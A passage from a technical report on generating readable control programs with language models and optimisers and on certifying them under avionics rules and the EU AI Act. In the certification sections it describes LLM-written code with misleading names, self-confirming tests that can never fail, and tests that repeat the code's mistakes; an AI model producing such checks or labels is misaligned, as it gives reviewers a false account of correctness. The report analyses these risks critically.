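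The exact decision diagrams built by Boniol and colleagues are also too large to read. Reordering the binary digits of the inputs shrank the largest one only from 902,180 nodes to 483,638.

The software moved the digits for τ, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, to the end of the order, which suggests that τ affects the advisory less than the other inputs do. Boniol and colleagues therefore question the decision to divide the 45 networks by τ. The diagrams can also be used to check properties that compare two inputs. The team confirmed that, in all five tables, the advisory is always "clear of conflict" when a distant intruder follows directly behind at the same speed or slower.

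The dtControl results suggest one reason why the ACAS Xu table is hard to shrink. The largest reductions came from tables that allowed several actions in a state, while the tree for the aircraft table, which has one action per state, still needed 913,857 nodes. ACAS Xu also has one best advisory per state. A designer could instead accept any provably safe advisory, perhaps using formulas like those Jeannin and colleagues derived for ACAS Xa. The tree might then be much smaller, but it would no longer match the table.

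### Searching for programs and formulas

Developers can also search for a controller without copying an existing one. They define a small language, and a program generates controllers in it, tests them in simulation, keeps the best and alters or combines them to make new ones. A language with four measurements, one symbol for a constant and three operations (add, multiply and take the smaller value) contains about 159 million formulas that use five operations and about 48 quadrillion that use ten. Removing measurements or operations from the language makes the search easier but may exclude every good controller.

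*Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes methods that search directly for a readable controller from those that fit a formula or program to a trained network. It argues that a fixed language or a limited search space often restricts the direct methods, while methods that copy a network give little insight into how to improve a controller. Bastani and colleagues report that an early program-search method, published in 2018, did worse than neural networks even on cart-pole, a task VIPER solved with a decision tree containing a single test.

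### Language models as the source of candidates

A language model trained on code removes the need for the specially designed language, because it writes in an ordinary programming language. It also tends to produce short programs like those a person might write. Bosio and Mueller (2024), in *Synthesizing Interpretable Control Policies through Large Language Model Guided Search*, gave StarCoder2, an open model with 15 billion parameters, a description of the task and two of the best programs so far, and prompted it for a better one. A simulator ran each new program for 1,000 steps and scored it. Good programs went into a database, which supplied the examples for later prompts. The team kept ten separate populations of programs to keep the search from settling too early on one idea.

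A run took about ten hours on one graphics processor and produced roughly 10,000 programs. One task was to swing a hanging pendulum upright with a motor that has only a sixth of the torque needed to hold it out horizontally. The best program, with its inputs renamed, was:

```
a = arctan2(-sin_lean, cos_lean)
if abs(a) < 0.5:
    torque = 5*a - 0.9*speed
else:
    torque = sign(speed)
```

The lean is the angle from upright in radians, and the first line computes its negative. If the pendulum is within 0.5 radians (29 degrees) of upright, the program applies torque against both the lean and the motion. Otherwise it applies full torque in the direction the pendulum is moving, like someone pushing a swing. The simulator limits the torque to between −1 and 1.

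| Lean | Speed | Torque | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | −0.5 | Pushes back towards upright |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | −1.4, limited to −1 | Resists the fall with full force |
| 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.14 | Lets the pendulum coast back |
| 2.0 | 0.3 | 1 | Adds energy to the swing |
| 3.14 (hanging straight down) | 0 | 0 | Does nothing |

The last row shows a fault that a careful reader can find without running the program. A pendulum that hangs perfectly still has no direction of motion, so the program never starts it. In practice the slightest disturbance would set the pendulum moving, but the program would not meet a requirement to start from rest.

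Even a five-line program can mislead a reader. Bosio and Mueller also wrote the program as a formula, which gives the torque near the top as 5θ − 0.9θ̇, where θ is the lean and θ̇ the speed. At a lean of 0.1 and no speed, the torque is +0.5, which would push the pendulum over. The formula appears to omit the minus sign that is in the first line of the code.

The paper's second program moves a cup to catch a ball on a string. Several of its conditions test for positions beyond 0.8, but the cup can't move past 0.25, so this code never takes effect. The researchers removed it. They also noticed that the ball often hit the side of the cup, so they added two lines to lower the cup slightly when the ball swings above it. The program then missed far fewer catches in 10,000 trials. Nobody could make such a specific correction by editing a network's weights. The paper does not compare either program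 with a neural controller.

### Letting an optimiser choose the numbers

Language models are better at proposing the structure of a controller than at choosing its numbers. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues, 2025) therefore splits the work between a language model and an optimiser. The model writes a program, and a script replaces each number in it with a parameter. The optimiser then makes small random changes to the parameters for 100 rounds and keeps those that raise the score. The table gives scores out of 1,000.

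| Task | Language model alone | With the optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 533 | 591 |
| Ball in cup | 575 | 755 |
| Cheetah (two-legged runner) | 159 | 252 |
| Four-legged robot | 62 | 181 |
| Unitree A1, a simulated commercial robot | 34 | 153 |

The best pendulum program has almost the same structure as the one above, but it switches modes at 0.48 radians and reacts more strongly near the top. The walking programs are still poor. The cheetah program reached 2.5 metres per second, but full marks require 10.

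All five programs have fewer than 35 lines, but some are confusing to read. The ball-in-cup program checks whether a distance is greater than −12.071, which is always true. The program for the four-legged robot adds random noise to its own commands. The cheetah program describes its inputs as eight positions followed by nine velocities, but then gives the name `vel` to the fourth to sixth values, which are positions. A reviewer who trusted the name would misunderstand the controller. The language model chose the names and comments, and the search scored only behaviour, so nothing checked whether they were accurate.

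*Code to Control* (2026) divides the work further. The language model writes formulas that turn raw measurements into useful quantities, and an optimiser fits a grid of weights that turns those quantities into motor commands. With six requests to the model per task, the method beat the published scores of CQL, a learning algorithm that trains networks on recorded data, on all ten simulated robots. On half-cheetah it scored 3,959, while two earlier methods in which a language model writes code for a planner scored below zero. A reviewer can read the formulas, but the weights are again numbers that no engineer chose, though far fewer than in a network.

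### From a lunar lander to a walking humanoid

Several studies have tested generated programs on the same simulated lunar lander, which must touch down gently using three engines. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write the programs, showing it images of each failed attempt along with the score. A score above 1 means a successful landing every time. On ten test landings, the programs averaged 0.819, against 0.846 for neural controllers trained with PPO, a standard algorithm, so neither was reliable. The programs had averaged 1.09 on the landings used to develop them, so they had partly adapted to those cases.

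In *Code Evolution for Control*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to produce a 59-line program that landed 70% of the time, compared with 60% for a network trained with PPO. The program's average reward was lower, at 144 against 214, because its failures were worse. A reader can see from the code that the main engine fires at lower descent speeds as the craft nears the ground, with thresholds of 1.0 when high up, 0.5 in the middle and 0.2 near the ground. But it's hard to tell from the code that three in ten landings will fail. If the researchers measured success on the same ten runs they used for scoring, the program landed only one more time than the network.

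By November 2026, writing a controller for the lander was no longer difficult for coding agents, which are language models that can run programs and revise their work. *ControlHarbor* (Wei, Ali and colleagues, 2026) gave agents one hour to write a controller as a single Python file, and banned neural networks in the file so that an engineer could read the result. Every lander session passed, and the best program on the standard task scored 274, against 264 for the PPO network.

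The harder tests used simulated robots that hop or walk. Three Claude models each made three attempts at every task. The speed tasks required the robot to travel a minimum distance and earn at least 90% of a reference network's reward. The robustness task also required the humanoid to keep walking under several changes that the reference network could handle. These included a push but not weaker motors.

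| Task | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.1 | Sonnet 5.5 | Best passing program | Reference network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper, speed | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3,450 | 3,532 |
| Two-legged walker, speed | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 5,265 | 4,701 |
| Humanoid, speed | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 6,315 | 5,579 |
| Humanoid, speed and robustness | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 6,027 | 5,579 |
| Humanoid, 100-newton pushes | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | none | – |

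A readable program can therefore match or beat a trained network on a difficult task, although most attempts fail. Each reference network came from a single training run, so a better-trained network might score higher.

The successful humanoid programs were versions of textbook walking methods. One such method, SIMBICON, steps through the phases of a stride and corrects the robot's balance. An engineer could compare such a program with the published method. The hopper and walker programs computed each motor command as a weighted sum of the measurements plus a rhythmic signal for the legs. The agents wrote their own search programs to find the weights. The formula is simple, but a walker with 17 measurements and six motors needs up to about 100 weights, and nobody can say why a particular weight has its value.

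Programs designed only for speed were fragile. The hopper and walker programs failed under almost every change to the physics, and all three humanoid programs fell when the motors were 20% weaker. When Wei and colleagues made robustness a requirement, two of nine sessions met it, but a network trained under varied physics and pushes did not. Under stronger pushes, however, a network trained with pushes, sensor noise and delays stayed up and moving in 95% of runs, compared with 67.5% for the best program.

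Wei and colleagues tested each walking program on 40 simulated runs that the agent had not seen. Even if a program succeeded in all 40, its true failure rate could be as high as 7.2% at 95% confidence. The researchers stress that none of their tests is a proof and that they did not try the controllers on real machines.

An agent may need less trial and error to write a controller if it can read the simulator's source code. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-6 Astra, the source code of games and control exercises. Its programs matched or outperformed conventionally trained controllers with far less trial and error, and in some tasks they worked without any. For a real aircraft, a developer would have to rely on a simulator that only approximates flight, and the agent might build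 the simulator's mistakes into the controller.

### Code written to a formal specification

When engineers already know what a function should do, a language model can write the code and a proof tool can check it. Requirements for C code can be written in ACSL, a formal language whose statements sit next to the functions they describe. For the drone rule used earlier, the central line could be:

`ensures \result == 1 <==> enabled && (time_s < 25 || range_ft < 2000);`

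This states that the function returns 1, meaning "climb", exactly when the condition holds. If the model wrote "and" instead of "or", the proof would fail, because an intruder 20 seconds away at 5,000 feet would not trigger a climb.

*Towards Specification-Driven LLM-Based Generation of Embedded Automotive Software* (Patil, Ung and Nyberg, 2024) proposed spec2code, a framework in which such tools send the problems they find back to the model until the code passes. The paper tested a minimal version without this feedback on three functions from the truck maker Scania, and found that a model could still produce formally correct code. The November 2024 study predates the models that wrote the walking programs, and three cases are too few to estimate a success rate.

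This method solves a different problem from the search for a pendulum controller. An ACSL statement describes what one function returns for given inputs. "The pendulum shall be upright within ten seconds" is a closed-loop property that depends on the motor, gravity and hundreds of successive commands, so a proof would also need equations for the motion. A developer could combine the two methods by searching for a control law in simulation, writing it as a specification and then proving that the embedded C code follows it. The proof would catch a minus sign omitted from the C code, provided the specification had the right sign. An authority would still have to decide whether to accept the result.

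### Why camera images don't suit readable controllers

The shortest controllers had few inputs, each with a physical meaning, such as a temperature, an angle or a speed. A colour camera image of 128 by 128 pixels, the size used for the runway signs, contains 49,152 numbers, none of which has such a meaning on its own. A tree could test whether one pixel's red value exceeds a limit, but the test would become meaningless if the sign moved slightly to one side.

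In Pong, the network played from screen images, but the tree VIPER produced received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle, which other software had extracted. Bastani and colleagues consider this reasonable for safety-critical systems, partly because most proofs need such quantities anyway. In a car, however, the software that extracts a pedestrian's position is usually a neural network too. If it misses the pedestrian, the braking rule will not trigger, however readable it is.

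One partial exception is a racing game, in which programs generated by Hu and colleagues steered directly from images of 96 by 96 pixels. They scored 96.4 out of 100 on test tracks, against 94.5 for a PPO network. But the game draws its road and grass in nearly uniform colours, so a program can find the road with simple colour rules. Such rules would fail on a real road with shadows, rain or worn markings.

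Newer robots can use a language model for perception as well. *Embodied First Exam* (2026), a survey of coding agents in robotics, describes a system called Agent as Policy, in which a general-purpose agent interprets camera images, writes programs and sends commands to real robots. An engineer can read those programs, but a neural network still interprets the images.

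## Taking a generated controller through certification

A language model can write a short controller within an hour, but the developer still has to convince an approval authority that the controller is safe. Supporters of generated transparent controllers expect this to be easier than for a neural network, because people can read the controller and proof tools can check it.

### The case for output that people or machines can check

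Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). Developers often add a separate explanation to a model that nobody can read. Rudin objects that such an explanation must sometimes be wrong, because if it matched the model on every input, nobody would need the model. She also disputes that readable models are less accurate, at least when the inputs have clear meanings. In one of her examples, a few rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend.

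That example concerns single predictions about people, whereas a controller makes hundreds of linked decisions. The evidence for controllers is more mixed, as short programs matched networks on some simulated robots but handled strong pushes less well.

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro propose relying on proof instead of reading the program. A powerful AI would search for both a program and a proof that the program meets a specification. A small, trusted checker would then confirm the proof, so nobody would have to trust the AI. This works because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, just as confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 is easier than finding the factors of 8,051.

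*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) divides the task into three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that produces a checkable certificate. For a collision-avoidance system, these could be the equations of flight, a minimum separation, and a proof that the aircraft never come closer than that. If the equations assume that the intruder flies straight, the certificate does not cover an intruder that turns.

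The two approaches suit different controllers. A decision diagram with 483,638 nodes is useless to Rudin's human reader, but a proof checker could handle it. A person could read a ten-line program that has no formal specification, but a proof checker would have nothing to check it against. An aircraft developer would want both kinds of evidence, because a proof can establish that a program meets its specification, while a reader may notice that the specification is wrong.

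### Ten branches under the avionics objectives

Consider an invented drone controller with ten branches. A language model wrote its structure, and an optimiser set its numbers in simulation. Once a second, the controller returns a climb rate in feet per second. A negative number means descend, and zero means fly level.

```
gap = h + 0.37 * v * t
if not enabled:  return 0
if t > 40:       return 0
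if gap > 600:    return 0
if gap < -600:   return 0
if gap >= 0:
    if t > 25:   return 10
    return 25
if alt < 500:
    if t > 25:   return 10
    return 25
if t > 25:       return -10
return -25
```

Here `h` is the drone's height above the intruder, `v` is how fast that height is changing, `t` is the time in seconds until the aircraft are closest, and `alt` is the drone's altitude. The first line roughly predicts the height difference at that time. Suppose a failure could be catastrophic, so level A applies.

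| Objective | Easier than for a network? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| High-level requirements are accurate and complete | No | Engineers have to write them either way |
| Low-level requirements comply with and trace to them | Yes | Reviewers can match each branch to a rule |
| Safety assessors receive derived requirements | Yes | Reviewers can spot a branch that no requirement explains |
| Source code complies with low-level requirements | Yes | A person can read 13 lines |
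| The program withstands abnormal inputs | Slightly | Testers still have to think of the inputs |
| Tests cover the code's structure | Yes | Each branch is a distinct piece of behaviour |
| Running time stays within its limit | Slightly | Both do a small, predictable amount of work |
| The program works on the aircraft's computer | Slightly | There is less arithmetic to compare |
| The developer controls versions and records | No | The work is the same |

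Review is the part of certification that benefits most from readable code. A reviewer can see that the `alt < 500` branch keeps the drone from descending near the ground, and can ask which requirement it implements. Nobody could do this for an individual weight in the runway-sign network, so that team needed a second network and a monitor.

Some proofs become simple enough to do by hand. The program never commands a descent when the altitude is below 500 feet, because only the last two lines return a negative number and the program reaches them only when `alt < 500` is false. This holds even if 0.37 is changed to another value. Proving the same property for a network needs a specialised tool, although the best tools are now fast.

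But the hand proof has a gap. When a sensor fails, software often stores the value NaN ("not a number"), and `alt < 500` is false if `alt` is NaN. The program can therefore command a full descent when the drone's altitude is unknown. DO-178C requires tests with abnormal inputs, which should expose the fault. A bounded model checker, which explores all executions up to a set length, could also find it. Zrelli and colleagues used one called ESBMC on their drone's collision-avoidance code, leaving the inputs unspecified so that the tool could explore their possible values. They also found coverage analysis useful on automatically generated code.

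Ten tests, one for each `return`, achieve full decision coverage of the invented program, and also MC/DC because each decision has a single condition. But if `v` is zero in all ten, the tests would pass with any number in place of 0.37. Coverage is more informative here than for a network, but it doesn't show whether the constants are right.

Engineers can calculate a worst-case running time for both the program and a neural network, so timing gives the program only a limited advantage. The program makes at most seven comparisons, while a small ACAS Xu network performs about 13,000 multiplications, the same number every time. Readable code has a clearer advantage over controllers that run a solver, because a solver's running time can vary.

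None of the objectives in the table guarantees good closed-loop behaviour. Suppose the drone is flying level at 400 feet, and an intruder at 950 feet will pass overhead in 22 seconds. The program commands a climb of 25 feet per second. Someone reading only that branch of the program would predict a collision, because climbing for 22 seconds adds exactly 550 feet. The table shows what happens instead if the drone follows each command immediately.

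| Second | Drone's altitude | Command |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 400 to 475 ft | climb |
| 4 | 500 ft | descend |
| 5 | 475 ft | fly level |
| 6 | 475 ft | climb |
| 7 | 500 ft | descend |
| 8 | 475 ft | fly level |

The drone oscillates around 500 feet and ends up closer to the intruder than if it had done nothing. Every line of the controller is readable, but the fault appears only when someone simulates the encounter or works through it second by second. Engineers would still need simulations and closed-loop proofs, although these would be easier to do for 13 lines of code than for a neural network with 13,000 weights.

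### Why the language model does not need approval

DO-330 is the avionics guidance on tool qualification, the evidence that lets a developer rely on a tool. The required rigour depends on what an error in the tool could do and on the software's assurance level. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, gives the resulting tool qualification levels (TQLs), where TQL-1 is the strictest:

| Possible effect of a tool error | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
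|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puts an error into the airborne software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Misses an error, and the developer has used the tool to justify reducing other checks | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Misses an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A language model that writes level A code belongs in the first row, so a developer who used its output unchecked would need to qualify the model at TQL-1. Conventional code generators can qualify, and AdaCore, which sells tools for safety-critical software, notes that DO-330 discusses which checks a developer may then skip. The tool's supplier must specify what the tool does and its limits. *ESBMC*, a 2026 survey of the model checker, adds that the developer needs a verification plan, a process for reporting faults and strict control over which version engineers use. It also warns that each release that changes the tool's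 abilities may need to qualify again.

A language model would be much harder to qualify, because nobody can list the correct output for every possible prompt and a supplier may replace the model within months. *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs* (Seres, 2025) considers DO-330 qualification currently infeasible for language models. Seres works for Astra Labs, which builds language-model tools for this kind of development.

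Developers can avoid having to qualify a tool by verifying its output, because DO-178C requires qualification only when they rely on that output without verifying it. In September 2026, EASA applied the same principle to AI-based tools, stating that those whose outputs are "fully and independently verified" may not need qualification. If developers rely on outputs without that check, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk.

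The aircraft would then carry only the 13 lines, and the authority would judge those lines and the evidence for them. That evidence would still hold if the language model produced a different program the next day or its supplier withdrew the model. The same reasoning can apply to a neural network, because reading a tool's output is not the only way to verify it. The training software for HorizontalCAS needs no special trust if the developer checks the finished system against every table entry.

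For a program to be "fully verified", the developer has to complete every applicable objective as if a new employee of unknown ability had written the code. It is not enough for an engineer to glance at the program and run a few simulations.

### When the model also writes the evidence

Developers will also want to use language models for requirements, tests and proofs, since these take much of the time. The risks differ.

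| Also written by the language model | What could go wrong | What the developer still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | A mistake becomes the definition of correct behaviour | People who check them against the drone's purpose and hazards |
| Tests | The tests repeat the mistake in the code | Expected results from an independent source |
| Proofs | The proof establishes the wrong statement | A trusted checker, and people who review the statement |

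Proofs are the safest of the three to delegate, because a checker rejects a faulty proof no matter who or what wrote it. The checker would need TQL-5, or TQL-4 at levels A and B if the developer used proofs to reduce other checks. But a valid proof can still be worthless. For example, a language model could prove that the drone never descends when `alt` is both below 500 and above 600, which is true of any program because `alt` can never be both.

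Tests need more care. Seres gives the example of a function that converts a sensor reading into a temperature. A language model writes a test that should compare the function's output with the correct temperature, but the test gets the "correct" temperature by calling the same function. The test can never fail, and a coverage tool would still count the lines it ran as covered.

A less obvious version of this problem occurs when the model misinterprets a requirement. Suppose the requirement forbids descending below 500 feet above the ground, but the model treats `alt` as height above sea level. If it writes both the code and the tests, both contain the same error and the tests pass. Near an airfield 1,000 feet above sea level, a drone flying 200 feet above the ground would have an `alt` of 1,200, so the code could let it descend into the ground.

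Using a different language model for the tests would catch some of these mistakes. But language models learn from much of the same text, so two of them may misread a sentence in the same way, just as the runway-sign team's two networks could share a gap in their data requirements. A person who works out the expected results from the requirement, without seeing the code, is a more independent check.

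### Requirements written to fit the code

A developer could generate the program first and then write a requirement describing each branch, such as "When the drone is below 500 feet and the intruder is above it, command a climb." Every line would trace to a requirement and every test would pass, but this would show only that the code matches requirements derived from it. Those requirements would also make the bouncing around 500 feet required behaviour.

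Supporters can reply that engineers often learn what they want from a prototype. They can add that the safety assessors receive every derived requirement and can ask why the drone should climb towards an intruder. This defence holds only if the assessors reject "because the program does it" as a reason. A developer can make the trail from requirements to program more convincing by fixing the high-level requirements before the search starts and withholding some test encounters from the generator.

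### Constants that nobody can justify

The multiplier 0.37 in the first line of the program is easy to read but has no obvious justification. If both aircraft keep their present climb rates, the correct multiplier is 1. Suppose the drone is 300 feet above the intruder, the height difference is shrinking by 20 feet per second, and the aircraft will be closest in 20 seconds. At that point the drone would be 100 feet below the intruder, but the program calculates that it will be 152 feet above and commands a climb.

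An engineer could defend this choice afterwards. Descending would take the drone through the intruder's altitude, and a multiplier below 1 makes such crossings less common, which may be why 0.37 scored well. Or the simulator may have had unusually noisy climb rates, in which case the number could be wrong for the real drone. The engineer can't tell from the program which explanation is right.

Testing whether the requirements hold across a range of values is more reasonable than demanding that every constant be derived from first principles. That demand would also exclude many hand-written controllers, because they contain tuned numbers too. If simulations and proofs show that every multiplier from 0.2 to 1 is acceptable, the developer needs to justify only the range. If the program is safe at 0.37 but fails at 0.36 and 0.38, the optimiser has probably fitted the number to its test encounters.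 Engineers can run this analysis on the program's one multiplier, but a network with 13,000 weights has no comparable set of meaningful numbers to vary.

The defence is weaker for programs with more constants. The walking programs with about 100 weights have simple formulas, but an engineer who tried three values for each weight would have about 3¹⁰⁰ combinations to check.

### Programs too large to read and reviewers who approve too easily

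At one minute per node, reading the half-cheetah tree, which has 9,757 nodes, would take about four weeks of full-time work. The ACAS Xu diagram, which has 483,638, would take about four years, and by the end the reader would hardly remember the first nodes. A program of that size can still pass an exhaustive check or a proof, but it has little advantage over a network that passes the same check. Developers who want a controller that people can review by reading therefore need to set a size limit before the search and accept that some tasks have no good controller within it.

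Short programs create a different risk, because code that reads well can look more reliable than it is. Reviewers often take clear names and tidy comments as signs of care, but a language model can produce them even when the logic is wrong. In one of the generated robot programs, the name `vel` referred to positions.

Recent evidence on how carefully people check AI-generated code is mixed. In a January 2026 survey by Sonar, which sells code-checking software, almost all developers said they did not fully trust such code to be correct, but only 48% said they always checked it before committing it. The 16 experienced open-source developers in a randomised trial, published by the evaluation group METR in July 2025, were more selective, accepting fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. But they believed AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them 19% slower. Neither study involved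 certified software or measured how many faults reviewers missed, and the tools have improved a great deal since the trial.

Avionics reviewers work with checklists, written records and independent colleagues, so they may catch a larger share of faults than ordinary programmers do. They may catch a smaller share if a generator gives them ten times as much code to review. A developer could measure the share they catch by planting known faults in the code. If reviewers find 12 of 20, they have probably missed a substantial share of the real faults too, provided the planted faults resemble the ones language models make.

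Tools can take over some of the routine checking. DO-178C requires developers to define and follow coding standards. *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models* (2025) used a commercial analysis tool to check C++ code from several language models against MISRA C++, a set of rules for safer code. Such a tool can flag a forbidden construction in seconds, but it can't detect that a controller is wrong to make a drone climb towards an intruder.

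### What authorities and industry have agreed so far

EASA's statement on verified outputs is the clearest position from an aviation authority, but it appears in a discussion paper and is not binding. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists "Trustworthy AI tools" as a separate strand of the agency's work for 2024 to 2027.

The FAA has published less on the subject. Its *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2025) set an interim policy for the agency's own employees and contractors, not for companies seeking approval, and had a cancellation date of March 2026. The consultancy JDA Solutions knows of no FAA rule or advisory circular on using AI to design a large aircraft. In *BWB and AI* (2026), it expects the agency to judge AI output as final design data that must meet the existing safety requirements, and not to accept AI as a substitute for engineering judgment. This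 would match how DO-178C treats an unqualified tool.

Outside aviation, the draft standard ISO 22440 on functional safety and AI has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, according to ELISA. It could give carmakers the guidance on AI development tools that ISO/PAS 8800 lacks.

Companies are already selling products for this work. AdaCore's *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software* describes GNAT Foundry, which combines AI-written code with requirements and formal proof in SPARK, a programming language designed for verification. Ryan reported that Xcert AI, which helps engineers with certification and compliance requirements, was a finalist in EASA's 2026 competition. Seres advises developers to label everything AI produces, record whether a person has reviewed it, and describe the use of language models in the project's assurance plan. Without these labels, an assessor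 can't tell which documents came from an unqualified tool.

No manufacturer or authority appears to have publicly identified a certified aircraft system with flight code generated by a language model. Developers may already use such models without announcing it, since verifying a program need not reveal how it was first drafted. The claim that generated controllers pass more easily is therefore based on how the certification objectives work, not on past approvals.

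### Does the AI Act cover a program that AI wrote?

If the ten-branch program counts as an AI system under the AI Act, its developer may also have to meet the high-risk requirements that EASA's NPA 2025-07 would bring into aviation.

A July 2026 reform amended both the Act and the main aviation regulation, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). For AI inside products that the Act covers directly, the reform moved the start of the high-risk requirements to August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules* (2026). The amended *Article 3* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) keeps the definition of an AI system and specifies that a component has a safety function if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. Collision avoidance fits that description well.

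The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system depends on inference, and recital 12 excludes systems based on rules defined solely by people. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) interpret inference broadly, to include search and optimisation techniques. Under the guidelines, if a system has a feature of the definition during development, it need not keep that feature in use.

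The guidelines, read literally, seem to cover the ten-branch program. They exclude "basic data processing" that follows fixed, human-programmed rules, but only if no learning, reasoning or modelling took place at any stage of the system's life. A language model wrote this program's rules, and an optimiser chose the value 0.37 from simulation results.

The literal reading would also turn a spreadsheet program into an AI system once its maker used a language model to write part of it, even though the guidelines list ordinary spreadsheet software as outside the definition. The guidelines never mention AI-written code, so the Commission may not have intended this.

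The better argument that the Act does not cover the controller is that people defined its rules, because engineers reviewed each rule a machine suggested, found a reason for it and adopted it as a requirement. The word "solely" makes even this argument uncertain. Calling the language model a development tool would not settle the matter, because the software that trains a neural network is also a development tool, and the Act clearly covers many systems built that way.

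Readability does not determine whether a controller meets the definition. The guidelines also exclude some machine-learning models that approximate established optimisation methods while maintaining their performance. The developer of the Virginia insulin network could try to use this exclusion, because the network reproduces an optimiser's doses in less time. The definition might then cover a 13-line program but not the unreadable network. The exclusion may not extend to medical treatment, since the Commission's examples are weather simulation and satellite bandwidth.

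Lawyers had already criticised the draft guidelines on this point. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) found no obvious logic behind the examples and said the draft worsened the recital's contradictions about human-defined rules. The final guidelines are not binding, call for case-by-case assessment and leave authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

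Until a court or EASA decides, the certification records are the developer's best evidence. Requirements that engineers wrote before the search, together with a reason for each branch, would support the claim that people defined the rules. The multiplier 0.37 would be the hardest part to defend, unless an engineer replaced it with a value chosen from a justified range.
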